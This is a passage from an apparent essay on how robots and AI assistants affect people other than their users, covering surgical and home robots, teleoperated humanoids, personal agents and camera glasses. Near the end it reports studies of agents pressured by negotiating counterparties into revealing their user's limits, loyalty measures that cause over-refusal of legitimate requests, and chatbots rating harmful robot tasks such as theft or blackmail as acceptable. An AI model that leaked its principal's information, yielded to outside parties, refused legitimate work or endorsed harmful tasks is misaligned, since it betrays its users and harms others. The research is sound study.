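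The Commission planned to carry most existing standards over to the new regulation, with restrictions where they don't cover a new requirement. According to CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026), a trade association's report of an April meeting, the Commission expected to publish the first batch in the third quarter of 2026. It was checking for gaps in several areas, including autonomous behaviour. A listing for ISO 10218 therefore would not necessarily give a manufacturer a presumption of conformity with the requirements on stress or planned actions.

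The European Commission has also asked the standards bodies for work on ergonomics, including psychological stress, cognitive workload and communication between people and machines. The European Trade Union Confederation particularly welcomed this part. Such standards could take years. A neighbouring item in the request, on autonomous mobile machinery, is due in January 2034.

Until then, a manufacturer can build its own case from the risk assessment the regulation requires. For an arm that hands brackets to an assembler while a second worker packs boxes nearby, the manufacturer would identify both workers as exposed to the arm and describe what each needs to know about its movements. It would then test several combinations of speed, distance and warning with people who do this kind of work, ideally over whole shifts.

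The law requires stress to be "reduced to the minimum possible", so a good average rating would not be enough. If a slower approach or an earlier warning clearly reduced strain, the manufacturer would have to adopt it or explain why it could not. To test the duty to communicate, the manufacturer could stop the arm at random moments and ask operators what the arm will do next and why. A wrong answer would be more informative than a low clarity rating because it would show which movement people misread.

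The manufacturer should also record what it did not test. Evidence from 25-year-old technicians may not hold for a 60-year-old assembler, and the regulation requires manufacturers to allow for differences in operators' size, strength and stamina. Most industrial robots don't need an outside body's approval before sale, so finding problems by then depends largely on whether the manufacturer looks for unfavourable results. Machines that use self-evolving machine learning for safety functions face stricter checks.

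### Who is near a surgical robot

In most robot-assisted operations, the robot decides almost nothing. A surgeon sits at a console, often a few metres from the table, and the robot's arms reproduce the surgeon's hand movements inside the patient. The surgeon is the user. Several other people work much closer to the arms:

- The bedside assistant changes the instruments, holds tissue aside and applies suction.
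- The scrub nurse prepares and passes sterile equipment.
- The anaesthetist keeps the patient asleep and breathing, and has to reach the patient's head and the lines for drugs.
- The patient lies under the arms, unconscious and usually unable to move.

The bedside assistant has an unusual problem with legibility. Each instrument enters the abdomen through a small opening and pivots there. If 10 centimetres of the instrument are inside and 40 are outside, moving the tip 3 centimetres to the left swings the outer end 12 centimetres to the right. The surgeon sees only the tip, through a camera inside the patient. The assistant can watch the same picture on a monitor and may know what the surgeon is trying to reach, but she may still not expect the arm beside her head to move towards her.

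The assistant is like the people in Goyal's hallway, who knew the robot's destination but needed to know which side it would pass on. Showing the goal more clearly wouldn't help much in either case. She needs to know where the outside of the arm will go, and the easiest way to find out is often for the surgeon to tell her before moving it.

### What observers have seen in theatres

In robotic surgery, the surgeon moves away to a console, so the surgeon and the assistant can't rely on glances and touch as they would when the team is huddled around an operating table. Pelikan, Cheatle and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Operating at a Distance* through two years of fieldwork at two hospitals, with interviews and video recordings. They found that the team had to work harder to know what everyone was doing and feeling, and that team members developed new habits to restore their connection.

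Catchpole, Perkins and colleagues (2016), in *Safety, Efficiency and Learning Curves in Robotic Surgery*, watched 89 robot-assisted operations and recorded anything that disrupted the flow of work. They counted 9.6 disruptions an hour, mainly caused by problems with coordination, communication, equipment and training. The figures show that an operation can succeed even when the team repeatedly has to stop and sort something out, though they don't show how many disruptions the same teams would have had without a robot.

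Staff can describe effects that don't show up in a count. Randell, Alvarado and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of Robotic Surgery on Decision Making*, interviewed 44 theatre staff at nine hospitals, who saw both benefits and difficulties for the surgeon's decisions. A survey of surgeons alone would give a hospital a narrower view, because the surgeon gains a comfortable seat and a magnified image while much of the extra work of speaking up and moving around the robot's arms falls on staff at the operating table.

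In robotic surgery, serious harm falls mainly on the patient. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, examined 10,624 reports that the US regulator received from 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths. About 8.6% of the reports involved instruments that moved or operated unintentionally. A report doesn't prove that the robot caused the harm, and many incidents probably go unreported, so the figures can't give a reliable rate. But a patient under anaesthetic can't pull away from an unintended movement, whereas a factory worker might.

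### Robots that pass the instruments

A robotic scrub nurse hands instruments to the surgeon. A system called Penelope did this in a real operation in New York in 2005. Jacob, Li and colleagues (2012) built another, described in *Gestonurse*, that responds to hand signals so the surgeon doesn't have to speak. It recognised 95% of the signals correctly and was on average 0.83 seconds slower than a person.

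Both results measure task correctness, and both are respectable. Still, in an operation with a hundred requests, a 95% success rate means about five misread signals. The seriousness of each error depends on what happens next. A wrong instrument that stays on the tray delays the operation by a few seconds, but one that arrives blade first in the surgeon's hand could injure somebody.

The comparison also covers only part of a scrub nurse's work. A good scrub nurse anticipates the next instrument, helps count the swabs and needles, and notices when someone touches a surface that isn't sterile. If a hospital replaced the nurse with the robot, the rest of the team would have to take on these duties. Researchers who asked only the surgeon about the handovers could easily miss this extra work. Like the assembler with the new arm, the nurse may also object to losing the job, even if the robot passes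 instruments well.

### Autonomous steps

Few surgical robots on the market act with much independence. *Levels of Autonomy in FDA-Cleared Surgical Robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 49 robots that the US regulator cleared between 2015 and 2023. It placed 86% at level 1, where the robot assists but the surgeon stays in continuous control, and 6% at level 3, where the robot can propose a plan and carry it out once the surgeon approves it.

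Research systems have gone further. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that learned from recordings of surgical work and carried out a 17-step part of gallbladder removal by itself, including placing clips and cutting between them. It succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders tested, and could correct its own mistakes and follow spoken advice. The organs were outside a living body, so the robot didn't have to deal with breathing or serious bleeding.

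When a surgeon controls a surgical robot's arms, an assistant can ask the surgeon what comes next, but if an autonomous robot chooses its own movements, the surgeon may not know either. Both then have to follow the robot closely enough to stop it in time. Having the robot announce each step would help, but ten announcements a minute could drown out the anaesthetist. Kato and Arai's finding on voice guidance is a reason to test announcements with a full team before assuming that they make the work easier.

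Surgical robots come under the European Union's law on medical devices, which also requires any device that is a machine to meet the old machinery directive's requirements where these are more specific. From 20 January 2027, references to that directive will count as references to the Machinery Regulation, so its duty to communicate planned actions may then apply to autonomous surgical robots. Surgical assistants who attach or move a robot's arms would probably count as operators, but an anaesthetist who only works beside it might not.

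*Attitudes of Patients and Their Relatives Toward Artificial Intelligence in Neurosurgery* (Palmisciano, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2020) is a survey in which most respondents accepted AI that helps to plan an operation or warns of a complication, but only a minority accepted an operation that AI performs alone. None of them had experienced autonomous surgery, and their views may well change as the systems improve. But the results suggest that agreeing to "robotic surgery" does not mean agreeing to every level of autonomy.

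### The patient who cannot react

None of the comfort measures described earlier works for an unconscious patient during surgery. The patient can't step back or fill in a questionnaire, and a change in heart rate may reflect the anaesthetic, blood loss or pain. If researchers averaged discomfort over everyone in the theatre, they would either leave the patient out or count them as perfectly calm.

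Acceptance by the staff can't substitute for acceptance by the patient. Staff may like a robot because it spares their backs, or dislike it because it crowds the table, and both are good reasons for a hospital to listen to them. They may also spot dangers to the patient. But the patient bears the main risk, and a robot arm that occasionally jerks doesn't become acceptable to the patient because a surgical assistant has got used to it.

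Patients have to make their judgement before the operation, when they give consent. Their consent meets some of the conditions that make acceptance good evidence, because they bear the risk and can often refuse, unless the case is urgent or no other treatment is available. The weakest condition is the patient's knowledge. To make a real choice, a patient would need to know which steps the robot performs by itself, who can stop it, how often it has gone wrong and what the team will do if it does.

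Consent also can't cover every decision made during the operation. Suppose a patient has agreed to let a robot close a wound, and the robot hesitates halfway through. The surgeon could take over, which is slower but familiar, or let the robot try again. The patient might have had a firm opinion about this, but if no one asked beforehand, the surgeon has to decide on the patient's behalf. The surgeon is also the robot's user, and has a skill to practise and perhaps a trial to complete.

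A hospital could reduce that conflict by agreeing in advance on when the team must take over, and by giving the anaesthetist and the bedside assistant the authority to call a halt. It could also ask former patients to help write those rules, since they have been through surgery and can now give their views. They would still be judging on behalf of others, and patients who died or were seriously harmed could not take part. The hospital would have to learn about those cases from complication records and the families.

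## Homes

Usually only the buyer of a home robot agrees to it. Suppose a man buys one for his eighty-four-year-old mother, who lives alone in another town, and sets its tasks from an app on his phone. His mother lives with the robot, a carer works around it for an hour each morning, and his children chase it on Sundays. A neighbour who comes in for tea finds it in the kitchen. All of them are people nearby, but only the son chose the robot.

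Unlike factory assemblers, people at home have not been trained to work around a robot, and no line on the floor marks how far it can reach. Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*, point out that a home robot has to work without an expert present, while its owners still need to be able to change settings such as a medication schedule. It also works where people sleep, wash and argue. Half a metre may be enough distance in a hospital corridor, but few people would want a robot that close while they undress.

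Robohub (2016) defines a companion robot as one "capable of providing useful assistance in a socially acceptable manner". This definition requires the robot to be acceptable as well as useful, but doesn't specify who must find it acceptable. A son and his mother in the same home, for example, might disagree.

### Thirty-one household rules

The University of Hertfordshire's Robot House is an ordinary-looking suburban home where researchers study people and robots together. For example, its sensors detect whether the fridge is open or someone is sitting on the sofa. Researchers from the Trustworthy Robotic Assistants project applied formal verification there to a Care-O-bot, a mobile "robot butler" with an arm and a tray.

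Dixon describes the 31 behaviours that governed the robot's decisions. Each has a condition, a list of actions and a priority from 0 to 90. The robot carries out one behaviour at a time, and those with higher priority take precedence. For example, if the fridge has been open for more than 30 seconds and the robot has not yet alerted anyone, it turns its light yellow and drives to the living room. There it turns the light white, says "The fridge door is open!" and offers on its screen to go to the kitchen or wait. This behaviour has a priority of 60, and no other behaviour can interrupt it once it has started.

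The researchers turned the rules into a model with 130,593 reachable states. They then used NuSMV, a program that either proves a statement about such a model or finds a counterexample, to check two statements:

- If the fridge is open and the robot has not alerted anyone, it will eventually go to the living room and announce this. NuSMV found this false.
- If, in addition, the robot has already scheduled the fridge behaviour, it will eventually go and make the announcement. NuSMV found this true.

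The difference probably arises because other behaviours can delay the fridge rule. This is useful to know because someone who read only that rule might assume it always runs. The researchers also found a small bug, a wrongly set flag, by reading the rules rather than by running the checks. Dixon describes the checks as a sanity check and says it would be better to test statements drawn from the robot's requirements.

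The model did not include a person, and it represented timing poorly. The fridge rule ignores where the resident is. If the mother is standing at the open fridge putting away her shopping, the robot will drive to the living room and make its announcement to an empty room. If she is asleep on the sofa, it will wake her. Both runs satisfy the second statement. An engineer could add a rule about naps and verify that too, but would first have to ask her whether she would rather be woken or let the milk spoil.

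A robot's social behavior may affect whether people listen to it. Holthaus (2021), in *How does a robot's social credibility relate to its perceived trustworthiness?*, suggests that a robot that doesn't follow the social norms of its surroundings may have less authority as a safety monitor. For example, if a robot follows a resident to the bathroom door every day, she may pay less attention when it tells her that the oven is on.

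Owners can teach the Care-O-bot new behaviours, but a new behaviour may block an old one or never run. The researchers therefore built a check that compares the behaviours' priorities and conditions and points out possible conflicts. In a user study, participants found the teaching system significantly more helpful for understanding and resolving conflicts with this check, and they needed no technical background to use it.

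The check finds conflicts between rules, but people can disagree about a rule that conflicts with no others. For example, the son might add a rule that the robot messages him if his mother is still in her chair at ten. She may regard this as spying even if the rule is consistent with the other 31.

### Orange juice in the plant

*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) reports the best-known experiment from the Robot House, which tested what people do when a robot makes strange requests. Forty people aged 19 to 60 came one at a time, supposedly to make lunch with a friend, but the friend was out and the friend's robot received them. The robot worked properly for one group, while for the other it carried out a choice they had not made and sometimes drove the wrong way.

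The robot then asked each person to do four things:

- throw away a pile of the friend's unopened letters
- pour orange juice into a plant
- pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe
- log in to the friend's account with a password that the robot supplied.

People clearly noticed the faults. According to the summary in *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (2017), they rated the working robot as more helpful, reliable, competent and trustworthy, among other things, than the faulty one. But the two groups did not differ detectably in how willing they were to do what the robot asked. Twenty-seven of the 40 participants poured the juice. Willingness depended significantly on the request, especially on whether its effects could be undone.

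With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points, so it doesn't prove that faults have no effect on compliance. But it does show that low trust ratings are a poor safeguard, because a company that relied on a questionnaire would have expected people to be much more careful with the faulty robot than they were.

When Salem and colleagues asked participants to explain their decisions, 26 said in effect that they were following orders, with answers such as "I felt that I had to follow the robot's instructions". Six expressed regret. Eight mentioned that they were in an experiment, and the true number may be higher because nobody asked about this directly. Some saw the robot as an extension of the researcher, so they may have been trusting the university more than the robot.

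The evacuation experiment had the same weakness. But the Robot House had no smoke or alarm, so the pressure of an emergency can't explain why people there followed a robot they had just seen make mistakes. The person who stood to lose was also different, because the participants were guests and the letters, the plant and the account belonged to someone who wasn't there to object.

Salem and colleagues worry about more serious cases, such as a person with dementia who takes an overdose because a faulty robot repeats a medication reminder. An ethics board would be unlikely to approve a realistic test of this, but researchers can describe the error instead of staging it. *The impact of peoples personal dispositions and personalities on their trust* used an interactive storyboard and found that bigger errors by a home robot were associated with a greater loss of trust. However, a storyboard measures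 trust in an imagined robot, not whether people do what a robot asks, as Salem's participants so readily did.

### After the first weeks

Some of Salem's participants said they were so absorbed by the novelty that they would have done anything the robot asked. Pagliarani and colleagues note that novelty effects fade over weeks, but researchers have measured trust in robots almost entirely with questionnaires given after a single brief encounter.

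As the novelty fades, the mother might get bored and leave the robot in a cupboard, or she might come to rely on it. Pagliarani's team is most concerned about someone who trusts a robot too much after many uneventful handovers, when its parts may be wearing out. An owner can also trust a robot too little, if software updates improve it but the owner still judges it by what it could do in the first week.

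More than 50 million Roomba vacuum cleaners have worked in private homes, so people will clearly live with a robot that does one job close to the floor. But this is little evidence of how they would live with a machine as tall as they are that carries hot tea. Salem and colleagues ask what would happen if a robot worked correctly for two years and then made one serious mistake. They pointed out in 2015 that cars needed regular safety tests, while robots bought for the home did not.

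### What ISO 13482 covers

The main standard for home robots is ISO 13482, on the safety of personal care robots. The industrial standard described earlier does not apply to them. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers mobile servant robots, which can fetch and carry; physical assistant robots, which help people move; and person carrier robots. It deals with hazards from a robot's shape, noise, start-up, motion and autonomous decisions, and from people failing to notice the robot.

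The 2014 edition also has a section on hazards due to stress, posture and usage, so manufacturers can't dismiss strain as a matter of taste. But stress is only one reason to find a robot unacceptable. The mother might feel calm around her robot and still object to it reporting to her son.

Salem and colleagues point out that the standard does not consider the hazards of relying on a robot too much or too little. A robot could therefore meet it and still persuade a guest to throw away the post. They also note that trust involves more than physical safety. A person may trust a robot not to fall on her but doubt that the company behind it acts in her interests, for example if it might send health information to her doctor without telling her. BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, was in preparation in 2015.

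### Humanoids on sale

Trust in the company matters especially for the humanoid robots now on sale for homes, because its staff may be operating them. The best-known is NEO, made by the Norwegian-American company 1X. It is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription.

At launch, 1X promised that the first orders of NEO would reach homes in 2026. In July, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) still put NEO's arrival in American homes at the end of the year. By late October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, described NEO as already on sale but controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

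Bernt Børnich, who runs 1X, said that remote operators would do most of the work at first, according to The Jerusalem Post. Owners can book an operator for any chore that NEO doesn't know, and NEO is supposed to learn from the session. 1X has since announced a system that lets NEO generate and carry out actions by itself. But in July, Vargas (2026) wrote in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO, despite its impressive hands, still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores.

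The Chinese manufacturer Unitree similarly tells customers that most tasks will need remote operation, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*.

Demonstrations can mislead people about what home robots do by themselves. In September 2024, a 1X robot spent two days with the filmmaker Jason Carman, making coffee and helping with the cooking. Freethink's *Humanoid helpers are now entering our homes* reports that a person was operating the robot remotely while some of the company's engineers stood by.

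A test of task correctness gives the same result whether software controls NEO as it folds the laundry or an employee does so remotely. The mother may care a great deal about the difference, because an employee would see her underwear.

### What visitors know

The operators are 1X employees in the United States, who can see inside the home while they control the robot, according to Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025). Under the protections the company has announced, an operator can't take control without the owner's approval, the owner can mark rooms as off limits, the software can blur people, and rings on the robot's ears change colour while an operator is active. Børnich accepts that there is always some risk of a security breach, but says anyone who buys a NEO is "OK with that social contract".

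The mother, the carer and the neighbour didn't buy NEO. According to The Robot Report, 1X said that NEO would open doors for guests from the first day, so the neighbour may meet the robot before she meets anyone who could explain it. The ear rings are the only announced protection she can see, and she won't know what a change in their colour means unless someone has told her. Blurring hides her face but gives her no sign that anyone is watching, and it wouldn't disguise her voice if the operator can hear the room.

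Supporters of remotely operated home robots argue that people already give up some privacy when they let in a housekeeper or an electrician. But a visitor can see an electrician and lower her voice, while she may not know that someone is watching through a robot's cameras. *What The Rise Of Home Humanoid Robots Means For Privacy* (Sandoval, 2026) describes growing concern about surveillance, data collection and hidden operators. The concealment, at least, would be easy to fix, because the robot could tell guests at the door that a person is watching and offer to end the session. The robot's owner would have to agree in advance to honor a guest's refusal.

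The neighbour can also decline to come in, but the carer would risk her job by refusing, and a grandchild has to go where his parents take him. Given the conditions that make acceptance good evidence, continued visits by the carer or grandchild would show little about whether the robot is acceptable.

An informal poll in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* asked how people felt about NEO, a robot that learns from data collected in their home. Of about 870 respondents, 47% were unsure but thought a housekeeping robot would be awesome, and 39% called it awful and a total breach of privacy. Only 48 people were happy for NEO to train in their home. The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may not hold for other people. The question was also about owning the robot, not visiting a home that has one.

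### Trust before ability

1X calls NEO "approachable and comfortable to be around" and dresses it in a soft knitted suit in neutral colours. Pagliarani and colleagues argue that designs like this lead people to trust a robot before seeing what it can do, and they call this trust "borrowed, not earned". People judge a robot's abilities and character from its appearance quickly and largely automatically, and they have learned from decades of films to associate large eyes and soft features with kindness. Companies also build this trust with carefully chosen demonstration videos.

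In some research, cuteness made robot faces seem more trustworthy, and in one study a single brief encounter with a soft gripper significantly increased people's trust in robots. Some researchers have called cuteness in home robots a dark pattern, a term for design that manipulates people. Expressive behaviour can have a similar effect to cuteness. In experiments, people found a robot more likeable when it gestured as it spoke, even if some gestures were wrong.

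Pagliarani's team also cites the orange-juice experiment as an example of overestimating a robot. But that experiment compared a working robot with a faulty one and did not vary the robot's appearance, so it can't show that a soft or friendly body caused the overestimation.

There is a good case for approachable design when the robot is capable. If the mother finds the robot frightening, she won't let it carry the laundry upstairs, so she will never learn that it can do this safely. Pagliarani and colleagues describe this problem as self-reinforcing. They consider it worse to overestimate a robot's abilities than to underestimate them, because overestimation can lead to unexpected physical contact, whereas underestimation leaves useful abilities unused. The difference may be smaller for a frail person, who could fall while carrying the basket herself.

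The effect of a soft suit therefore depends largely on what the robot can do. If the robot reliably carries laundry, the suit helps its owner get past a mistaken fear. If the robot still needs an operator for many chores, the suit may lead her to credit it with the operator's skill. She might then expect the same care from the robot when it acts alone.

Pagliarani and colleagues recommend structured first sessions in which people see where a robot fails before they use it unsupervised. They also want standard signals for a robot's abilities and limits, which people could learn once, like traffic signals. The sessions seem worth trying, but Salem's participants saw the robot fail first and did as it asked anyway. A company that runs such sessions should check how people act afterwards, as well as what they say about the robot's reliability. The sessions would also miss anyone who first meets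 the robot later, such as the neighbour who comes to tea. The mother may have learned by then not to let the robot pour, but the neighbour can judge it only by its appearance.

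## AI assistants and the people affected who are not their users

The neighbour can see that there is a robot in the kitchen, but people affected by a software agent may not know it is involved. Suppose the son also has an agent that arranges his mother's care from his email account. It writes to the carer under his name and asks her to come at seven instead of eight. She changes her own family's breakfast to fit a request that the son may never have read.

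A robot usually affects people in the same room or street, but for software, physical distance often doesn't matter. It can affect the carer who receives the email, the son's colleagues when an AI note-taker transcribes their video call, a stranger on the bus when the son films through his smart glasses, and a guest who chats within range of his voice assistant.

Personal agents spread quickly in 2026. On 8 September, Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announced an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". Three weeks later, *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026) covered OpenAI's rival product. People in the US and Canada set up more than 10 million Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that about a quarter of the people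 who created a Muse use it daily, and that many connect it to their email or calendar. Meta plans a version in which even Meta cannot view users' content. That would keep the carer's messages from Meta, but the son's agent would still read them.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies and found five ways in which an assistant designed for one user comes to involve other people:

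- Several people share the assistant or its account.
- The assistant communicates with other people, or with their assistants, on its user's behalf.
- Separate users' data passes through the same memory or database.
- The assistant reads about other people in its user's messages and files.
- Its microphone or camera picks up people nearby.

Chen and colleagues count the recipient of an agent's email as directly involved because she communicates with the assistant. But the carer did not choose the agent and can't control it, so her position is close to that of the stranger on the bus. In the review's tally of the roles people play, recipients and others who deal with a user through an assistant make up 41 of 123, and people involved only indirectly another 23, which together is just over half. The tally reflects what researchers have studied, which may differ from what happens most often.

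### Can people tell that an AI is acting?

The observer in Dragan's model of legibility knows that she is watching a robot and only has to infer its goal. The carer has to work out whether an AI wrote the email, whom it is acting for, and what it is trying to achieve. She can tell from the son's name that the email was sent on his behalf, but the name also leads her to think that he wrote it himself.

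In December 2026 OpenAI began giving Dots their own email addresses, so that users can forward messages to them or copy them into conversations, according to Sharma (2026), in *OpenAI is giving ChatGPT Dots their own email addresses*. If the carer can recognise such an address, she will know an agent is on the thread, but not whether it is keeping a record or about to bargain over her hours.

Making a robot's movements legible usually lengthens its route, and disclosing an assistant's part in a message can harm its user's reputation. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and Matulic (2025) told 261 people how much AI had contributed to pieces of writing and collected 990 evaluations of the writers. Disclosure generally made writers seem less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable, especially in social and interpersonal writing.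 Readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant.

The son therefore has most reason to hide his use of the agent in personal messages, where authorship may well matter most to the carer. He can also persuade himself that there is nothing to disclose, and the carer has no way to check whether he is right. One participant in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) thought disclosure unnecessary because "I only used the AI as a reference".

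Smart glasses usually have a small light that shows when they are recording. *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 525 people in China about camera glasses, 293 as bystanders and 232 as current or potential wearers. Only 41% of the bystanders and 35% of the wearers considered the light sufficient. Many said that it was too small, that it was hard to see in bright surroundings, that a wearer could cover it, or that people who didn't know the product wouldn't understand it. The researchers had explained the light to everyone beforehand, so strangers in the street probably understand it less well. About 72% of the bystanders wanted a sound alert, which would work even for someone looking the other way but would be a nuisance in a hospital.

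### Predictability without a body to watch

A factory worker can learn what to expect from a robot arm by watching it for months, but the carer sees only one email at a time. She can't see the son's instructions, his calendar or the agent's memory of earlier conversations, all of which may affect what the agent does next. Its developer may also replace the underlying model between messages.

Assistants can also mistake people nearby for their users. Chen and colleagues describe voice assistants that did this, so that one person's words changed another's request or gave access to another's information. A guest who says "oh, just cancel it" to her husband could cancel someone else's grocery order. This happens partly because chat software commonly puts all human input under a single "user" role, and developers train the model to respond to that user.

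In the hallway experiments, people rated robots as more competent when the robots adapted to them. But an assistant that adapts to everybody can act against its user's interests. Chen and colleagues report that people on the other side of a negotiation have pressured agents into revealing their user's limits or making concessions. The carer might like an agent that readily tells her the most the son would pay, but he would have good reason to stop using it. Researchers have made agents more loyal, but the more loyal agents tend to refuse legitimate requests too often.

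### Comfort depends on noticing

A person who doesn't know that someone's glasses are recording her can feel comfortable, so a lack of discomfort may show only that the glasses are well disguised. To avoid this problem, researchers ask people about recordings they know of or can imagine.

Wang and colleagues described six scenes, including a shopping mall, a hospital, a work meeting and a gym. On a seven-point scale, privacy concern averaged 5.07 among bystanders and 4.59 among wearers. Bystanders worried most about strangers recording in a gym, at 5.46, but wearers on average considered that slightly more reasonable than not. In the gym, bystanders also demanded more than wearers were willing to give, by about one point for control over sharing and 0.8 points for prior consent.

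Depending on the scene, between 52% and 80% of bystanders said they would avoid the camera, and between 26% and 51% would ask the wearer to stop. In most scenes, only 10–15% would simply accept the recording, but 35% would at work. Wang and colleagues suggest that workplace relationships discourage people from objecting. An employer who took silence in a meeting as consent to an AI note-taker could make the same mistake as one who took assemblers staying at their benches as a sign of acceptance.

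Wearers who were more familiar with the glasses were less concerned about other people's privacy, while bystanders were about equally concerned however familiar they were. The survey compared different people at one point in time, so it can't show that anyone's attitude changed with experience. It also measured intentions, and someone who says she would ask a stranger to stop filming may just look away when it happens. More than 80% of participants had a degree, and only about 23% of the wearers had used such glasses.

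Designers can limit what a microphone or camera captures, although these devices have no equivalent of a robot's comfortable passing distance. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes a 150-person video study in which glasses that recorded only when triggered by speech did better than glasses that recorded continuously on some measures of privacy and social fear, though people might still prefer no recording at all.

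Few protections have been tested. Chen and colleagues identified 118 risks, of which 32 had a response that had been implemented or tested, 70 had only a proposed response, and 16 had none. One tested system crops the images from a headset camera and asks the user, but not the person in the picture, to confirm before it uploads them. Most ways for bystanders to opt out are still proposals.

### Losing options

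An assistant can affect people without recording or contacting them. The main example in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) is a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for everybody else to meet. The assistant has done its task correctly, and the others may think they were just unlucky.

Yang and colleagues measure this loss with empowerment, a quantity from information theory. It describes how much a person's actions determine what happens later:

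empowerment = I(her actions; the later state)

Here I is mutual information, measured in bits. Bystander disempowerment is the total reduction in this quantity over time, relative to a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

Suppose a colleague picks one of four time slots at random and gets one attempt to book a room. If all four are free, each choice leads to a different meeting, which gives log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the manager's assistant has already taken some of the slots, choosing any of those leads to the same result, no meeting.

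| Slots already taken | What can happen | Her empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| None | Four possible meeting times | 2 bits |
| Two | Two possible times, or no meeting | 1.5 bits |
| Three | One possible time, or no meeting | 0.81 bits |
| Four | No meeting | 0 bits |

To test the idea, Yang and colleagues generated simple grid worlds in which a simulated user and bystander headed towards their own goals while an assistant moved boxes to help the user. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the conditions. More capable assistants did not always do more damage. With the same layout, the result depended heavily on the assistant's objective, which suggests that developers could reduce the problem without making assistants less useful.

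The researchers built these worlds to expose the problem, so the percentages are not a good estimate of how often it happens in offices. Their simulated bystander also never complained or changed her plans. Empowerment is a proxy metric that doesn't take into account what people want, so the colleague would lose the same number of bits even if she had wanted to cancel.

### What makes behaviour appropriate

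In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue that people who disagree can live together because communities develop a shared sense of what is appropriate, which guides behaviour and helps to prevent or settle conflicts. Among strangers, this shared sense consists mostly of norms. A norm is behaviour that people encourage, or whose opposite they discourage, through an established pattern of approval and disapproval. Some norms are explicit rules, such as laws, and others are implicit, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation.

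Leibo and colleagues contrast this with AI alignment, which they say usually means getting an AI to do what its principal, the person it works for, intends. Some researchers extend the idea to a whole society by looking for values that everyone would share on reflection. Leibo and colleagues doubt that such values exist and worry that the search would end with one group imposing its own values. In their view, the son and the carer can want different things as long as they have a common understanding of, for instance, how much notice he should give before changing her hours.

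Leibo and colleagues also point out that appropriate behaviour isn't always morally good, since slave-owning societies considered slavery appropriate. So neither acceptance nor a community's norms can settle whether an assistant's behaviour is acceptable. Norms also depend on disapproval reaching whoever broke them. A stranger can glare at a man in camera glasses, but if the carer scowls at her phone, the scowl reaches neither the agent nor the son.

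Contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, applies similar thinking to information. As Wang and colleagues summarise it, a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of its context. Those norms depend on the setting, the roles of the people involved and the terms on which they share the information. The carer may properly tell the son that his mother has had a fall. If his agent repeats this to his employer to explain a missed meeting, the mother would have reason to object, even though the information is the same.

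Chen and colleagues report that assistants tested against such norms disclosed things they should have kept private and also withheld things they could properly have shared. A rule to say less would fix only the first problem. In one study, models leaked more in group conversations than in comparable one-to-one conversations.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel et al., 2024) describes alignment as a relationship between the assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it unduly favours one of them at another's expense, for example by serving its user in ways that harm society. This account includes other people under "society", but that category is so large that an agent could benefit society by saving millions of families time and still treat the carer badly.

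Some developers publish documents on how their models should behave. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude acts on, from everyone else. For example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation but should not represent that party's interests. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec similarly gives no authority by default to instructions that a model finds in an email or a web page. It sets general limits on harm, and the assistant should also avoid side effects that the user or developer might not want. An inconvenience to the carer would clearly count as such a side effect only if the son minded it.

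### Knowing the norm and knowing the facts

Language models can be very good at predicting what people consider appropriate. In 2025 Pontus Strimling and colleagues asked models to rate behaviour in 555 everyday situations and compared their answers with people's. GPT-4.5 came closer to the average human rating than any of the human participants did. However, an average does not show how individual people's views differ from it, and the questions described each situation, so the models did not have to work it out themselves.

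Real requests often describe only one side of a situation. *TrustMI* (2026), a study of how far assistants trust their users, includes a category of requests that affect someone the assistant knows about only from the user's account. In one, a user wants help wording a complaint to the landlord about a neighbour. The assistant may know how neighbours should behave without knowing what this one did.

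Missing facts matter even more when a model controls a robot. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) asked four chatbots available in December 2023 to rate robot tasks as acceptable or unacceptable, and as feasible or impossible. The tasks included ordinary chores and 31 harmful tasks, such as theft and blackmail. A chatbot failed if it wrongly approved even one task.

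| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable | Harmful tasks rated feasible | Impossible tasks rated feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 | 13 | 4 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 | 17 | 6 |
| Gemini | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 | 4 | 2 |

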